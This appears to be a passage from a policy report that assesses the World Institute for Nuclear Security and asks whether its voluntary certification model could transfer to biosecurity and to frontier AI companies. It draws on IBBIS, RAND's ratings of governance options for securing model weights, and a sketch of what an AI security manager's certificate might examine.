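WINS probably justifies its cost. In the 2016 surveys, 97 percent of certificate holders said they had had little or no opportunity to train in nuclear security before. Most governments that have pledged to secure radioactive sources have not put those pledges into national law, according to NTI's 2026 findings, and 47 countries have yet to ratify the amended convention on physical protection. A hospital technician who looks after a radioactive source in such a country can join WINS for free and read its guides without waiting for a new law.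 WINS spends less than 4 million euros a year, so even a modest improvement at a few dozen sites might be worth the money.

Voluntary work can also continue when governments lose interest. World leaders held their last Nuclear Security Summit in 2016. Neakrase (2026) wrote in *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* that momentum had since waned and that hopes that institutions would sustain it had "proven difficult to realize". WINS's membership has roughly doubled since 2018, but this has not stopped countries from backsliding.

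One objection is that supporting WINS gives governments an easy way to look active. Paying for scholarships is cheaper and less controversial than forcing operators to spend money on security. There is no sign that any government has put off a regulation because WINS exists, but such a delay would be difficult to detect.

WINS can have more lasting influence when regulators turn its advice into rules. Zambia's regulator, for example, drew on WINS guides when it prepared draft regulations. If Zambia adopts and enforces them, the advice could reach managers who would never join WINS or read its guides. Using the guides also saves a small regulator from starting from nothing.

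Nuclear safety training in the United States shows how a voluntary scheme can become part of a binding system. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to set training requirements for nuclear plant staff. The power companies were already developing a scheme in which INPO accredited their training programmes, and in 1985 the NRC endorsed that scheme instead of issuing a rule. A federal appeals court ruled in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (1990) that this was not enough, because Congress had asked for mandatory requirements. The NRC issued a binding rule in 1993 but continued to accept INPO's accreditation as a way of meeting it.

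Nuclear security has not reached that stage in most countries. NTI still supports WINS, but one of its 2026 recommendations is that governments make their commitments on radioactive sources legally binding.

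## WINS as a model for biological and AI laboratories

No published proposal seems to name WINS as a model for companies that build advanced AI. The best-known proposals in biosecurity (preventing the theft and misuse of dangerous biological agents and the knowledge of how to make them) do not name it either. NTI has founded a biosecurity body that resembles WINS, but other proposals have borrowed from different nuclear institutions, mostly the IAEA and national regulators.

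### Biosecurity

The organization most similar to WINS is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which NTI launched alongside the Munich Security Conference in February 2024 (NTI, 2024). IBBIS is independent, has its headquarters in Geneva and started with money from philanthropists. Its advisory group had 13 members from 12 countries. NTI called IBBIS "first-of-its-kind", a phrase it had also used for WINS in 2008. However, NTI did not mention WINS in the launch announcement or in its summary of the founders' proposal.

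WINS tries to improve people's judgement, whereas IBBIS began with software. Companies that make DNA to order use its Common Mechanism to check orders and customers, so that they do not supply the building blocks of a dangerous pathogen to someone who means harm. The software can flag a suspicious order even if the clerk who receives it has no security training. According to NTI, IBBIS's founders also planned to help research funders, universities and publishers set standards, and to draft proposals for governments to encourage or require biosecurity practices, but the plans NTI lists do not include certifying individuals.

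IBBIS grew out of an NTI programme that had also explored a biosecurity "seal of approval" for researchers. As NTI described the idea, researchers would earn the seal by following agreed practices, such as assessing the risks before a dangerous experiment and again before publishing the results. DNA suppliers, journals, funders and organisations that share pathogen samples could both award the seal and require it. Researchers who could not buy DNA without the seal would have a strong reason to earn it. That would address the main weakness of the WINS credential, which is that few employers and no governments require it.

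NTI planned to begin with a pilot at one or two organisations, but no such seal appears to be in general use. One difficulty is that a supplier that turned away customers without a seal could lose them to a less careful rival. Suppliers would need to act together, or a government would need to impose the same rule on all of them.

Other biosecurity specialists have taken their model from the IAEA. Millett, Dando and Shang (2024) proposed an education network structured like the International Nuclear Security Education Network, through which the IAEA works with universities. They also drew on an advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In *Lessons for Biosecurity Education from the International Nuclear Security Education Network*, Magne, Ibbotson and colleagues looked for good practice that the newly founded biological network could adopt, and stressed the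 need to keep its members engaged. Both groups want more life scientists to learn about security, but their work is not an argument for certifying security managers.

Biology already has a counterpart to the WINS Academy. The International Federation of Biosafety Associations certifies individuals who manage biological risks, and the U.S. State Department (2022) said it was working with the federation on a new certification in cybersecurity for biological laboratories. *State-of-the-Art in Biosafety and Biosecurity in European Countries* also lists a 2011 standard for the competence of biosafety professionals. Biosafety, like nuclear safety, mainly concerns accidents, so someone who meets that standard may know little about preventing theft. But biologists already know how to examine candidates, so they may have more to learn from WINS's confidential workshops and its reviews of whole sites.

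Demand for such help is probably growing. The number of maximum-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, rose from 13 in 2000 to 69 in 2023, according to NTI's *New International Biosecurity Organization Launched to Safeguard Bioscience*. These laboratories are in 27 countries, and national rules are often limited. The 2021 Global Health Security Index found that 94 percent of countries had no national oversight of dual-use research, meaning research that could help people do harm as well as good.

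Governments party to the treaty banning biological weapons have recognised the value of voluntary management standards, training and codes of conduct, according to *The vital importance of a web of prevention*. Others want compulsory measures. Bush School's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) calls for an independent US agency, citing federal oversight of nuclear power, air travel, finance and chemical production as precedents. Its nuclear precedent is therefore government regulation, which WINS was meant to supplement.

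### What AI researchers borrow from nuclear history

People who write about AI governance often refer to nuclear history, but mostly to its treaties, inspectors and arms races. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and does not discuss WINS.

The IAEA is often used as a model, and Hatz cites ten works that discuss it. Many of them express doubt that a similar agency could keep track of software, which is harder to monitor than nuclear material and changes faster. Others study the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, or the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some authors treat advanced computer chips as the equivalent of uranium, because governments can restrict the supply of both.

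The works on domestic regulation come closest to what WINS does. They recommend a strong safety culture, incident reporting, and outside audits. One suggestion is that private auditors check a company's governance and security under public supervision, while a public body tests the most dangerous models itself. These works mostly look at regulators such as the NRC and its aviation counterpart, so they assume that someone would have the power to require these measures.

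*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), from the Vienna think tank VCDNP, covers dangers such as criminals using AI to build or target a weapon of mass destruction. How an AI company should guard its own models is a separate problem, so the title could mislead a reader looking for an AI equivalent of WINS.

### RAND on voluntary and mandatory rules

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, addresses that problem. It examines how the United States gets private organisations to protect things such as chemical plants, the power grid, nuclear reactors, classified information and payment card data. It refers to seven sets of rules, although its list of cases has eight entries. All are American, and WINS is not among them.

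Their cases give several reasons to doubt purely voluntary standards. For years, an industry body ran a voluntary scheme for the electricity grid, but some companies did not fully follow it. The body asked for legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.

Self-assessment also did badly in health care and defence contracting. US health officials at first relied mainly on organisations' own assessments of how well they protected patient records, then began auditing a sample and found widespread failures. Defence contractors vouched for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 showed that some lacked basic measures, such as a second proof of identity at login. Many now need an outside assessment to win contracts. When a nuclear site rates itself with a WINS guide, no outsider checks the rating unless the site invites reviewers or its regulator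 examines it.

Government rules have failed in other ways. Officials went more than a decade without reviewing their cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and their legal authority over those plants' security lapsed in 2023.

Mitch and colleagues then rated four options for frontier AI companies, meaning those that build the most capable models:

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
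| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security standards that the government enforces | High | High | Heavy |
| Approval required for sales to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

The researchers did not choose a single best option. They thought strict government rules may be justified if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter arrangements may be enough if the risks are more moderate. Their ratings are informed guesses, because too little data is public to establish which existing schemes had produced the best security. They also interviewed relatively few people who worked at AI companies at the time.

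WINS would fit somewhere in the bottom two rows. The industry option includes a small version of the Academy, a committee that would set qualifications for outside auditors and companies' own compliance officers and oversee their training. But the scheme would also audit companies, publish which ones had passed and withdraw certificates from those that failed to fix problems, none of which WINS does with nuclear sites.

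### Which parts of WINS would transfer

If someone steals plutonium from a nuclear site, the next inventory should show the loss, and the police may recover the material. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are computer files, so a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. Nobody can later prove that every copy has been destroyed. Pathogens fall between the two, since a thief can take a tiny sample and grow more. Some AI companies also publish their weights for anyone to download, which has no real equivalent in the nuclear industry.

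This difference matters less for a body like WINS than for an inspectorate like the IAEA. WINS reviewers ask whether the police would arrive before a thief could remove a radioactive source. Reviewers at an AI company could ask whether staff would notice a large transfer of data and stop it before it finished. Advice on vetting employees, reporting mistakes and persuading sceptical managers that the threat is real would need little change.

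An AI institute would also serve far fewer organisations than WINS, which tries to serve sites all over the world and has certified only a tiny share of the people who work on their security. Only a few companies build frontier models, so the institute could teach the senior security staff of all of them within a year. Mitch and colleagues likewise thought that the small number of companies would allow closer attention to each. But it would also make confidential discussion harder. If six companies attended a workshop, participants could probably guess which one an anonymous story was about, whereas an unnamed site at a WINS workshop could be any of hundreds.

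The weakest-link argument that Nunn made for WINS in his article for the Council of American Ambassadors applies only partly to AI. Someone who wants the most capable model has to steal it from the company that built it, however weak security is elsewhere. But once several companies have models that could do serious harm, a thief can choose the least protected one. Rival companies then share an interest in helping whichever of them has the weakest security.

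Guidance is less settled in AI than in the nuclear field, where the WINS modules could draw on international conventions and a long series of IAEA publications. Mitch and colleagues found in 2025 that security standards for AI were still underdeveloped and that companies' published plans drew on a patchwork of sources. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* (2026) gives research funders a rapid screening process for proposals, but the part for biological projects done entirely on computers was still under development.

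WINS certificates last five years, which would be far too long for the technical part of an AI certificate. A manager who qualified in 2021 would have studied before AI agents became common in office work, and might now be responsible for thousands of them with access to company systems. The material on people and management would age more slowly. An AI institute could renew the two parts separately and give a short technical test every year.

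Trade secrets are probably a bigger obstacle than any of these. Many power companies serve different regions and lose little by helping one another, but AI companies compete for the same customers and staff. Details of how they protect a model may also reveal how they train or run it. Mitch and colleagues expected some AI companies to hesitate to let even government testers into their networks, partly to protect intellectual property. WINS noted a similar problem among companies that sterilise goods with radioactive cobalt. Independent reviewers would therefore work better than visits by competitors.

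Competition law is easier to manage. Rivals can generally discuss how to vet staff or respond to a break-in without violating that law. They would take more legal risk if they agreed to boycott a supplier or to delay their products until everyone had met a security standard. An institute could have a lawyer approve the agenda and keep prices and release dates out of the discussion.

### Who would ask for the certificate

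INPO's influence comes largely from the backing of an insurer and a regulator, which WINS lacks. In biology, research funders could provide similar backing. Members of the Bio Funders Compact promise to appoint a person or team to oversee biosecurity reviews of the research they fund, according to CEPI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding*. The published pledge does not mention a credential, but the funders could easily add one.

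For AI, the US government could create demand for certification through its own purchasing. If federal agencies could use only approved models, an option that Mitch and colleagues rated, each developer would need an audit by an accredited outside assessor with expertise in AI security. A certificate would be a convenient way for an assessor to show that its staff were qualified. But the requirement would apply only to companies that wanted to sell to the federal government.

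An industry scheme would need qualified auditors too, but Mitch and colleagues thought companies would have less reason to join it. Some frontier AI companies already have outsiders test their defences, and they could ask for certified testers without waiting for a scheme or a law.

Audits would probably create demand for certified auditors sooner than for certified security managers. An auditor might accept a manager's experience instead of a certificate, unless the rules defined who was competent to run a company's security.

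### What an AI security certificate might examine

As an illustration only, a certificate for the security manager of an AI company could test whether the candidate can:

- find out where every copy of the weights is and which people, programs and suppliers can reach it
- limit how much data can leave those systems, and decide who may approve an exception
- vet and supervise employees with sensitive access, including those who are leaving for a competitor
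- control what AI agents may do inside the company, and keep records that the agents cannot alter
- respond to a suspected theft, including when to shut systems down and whom to tell
- explain to the board why a product launch should wait

Multiple-choice questions would cover some of this, but the last two require judgement under pressure. A better examination would give candidates an invented company, a confusing set of alarms and an impatient chief executive, and have experienced practitioners mark their decisions. That would cost more than the WINS examination, but might still be affordable with only a few hundred candidates.

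Even a good certificate would have limits. For example, an intruder could still get into an AI company's business systems through software the company bought from a supplier.

Well-trained staff could reduce the damage by keeping a list of outside software, limiting what each product can reach and removing access that nobody needs. They could also keep business systems separate from the model weights, so that a thief who reached the salary records would not automatically have access to the weights.

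Certification would not enable staff to repair a hidden flaw in another company's product. It also would not give a manager the authority to reject software that the rest of the company wants, or the budget to watch for intruders all night. An automated attack may finish before an employee has read the first alarm, so a company would need defences that cut off access automatically. Its suppliers would need good security too. An AI institute that trained only the staff of frontier companies would miss those suppliers, so it might have to reach a great many organisations after all, as WINS does.
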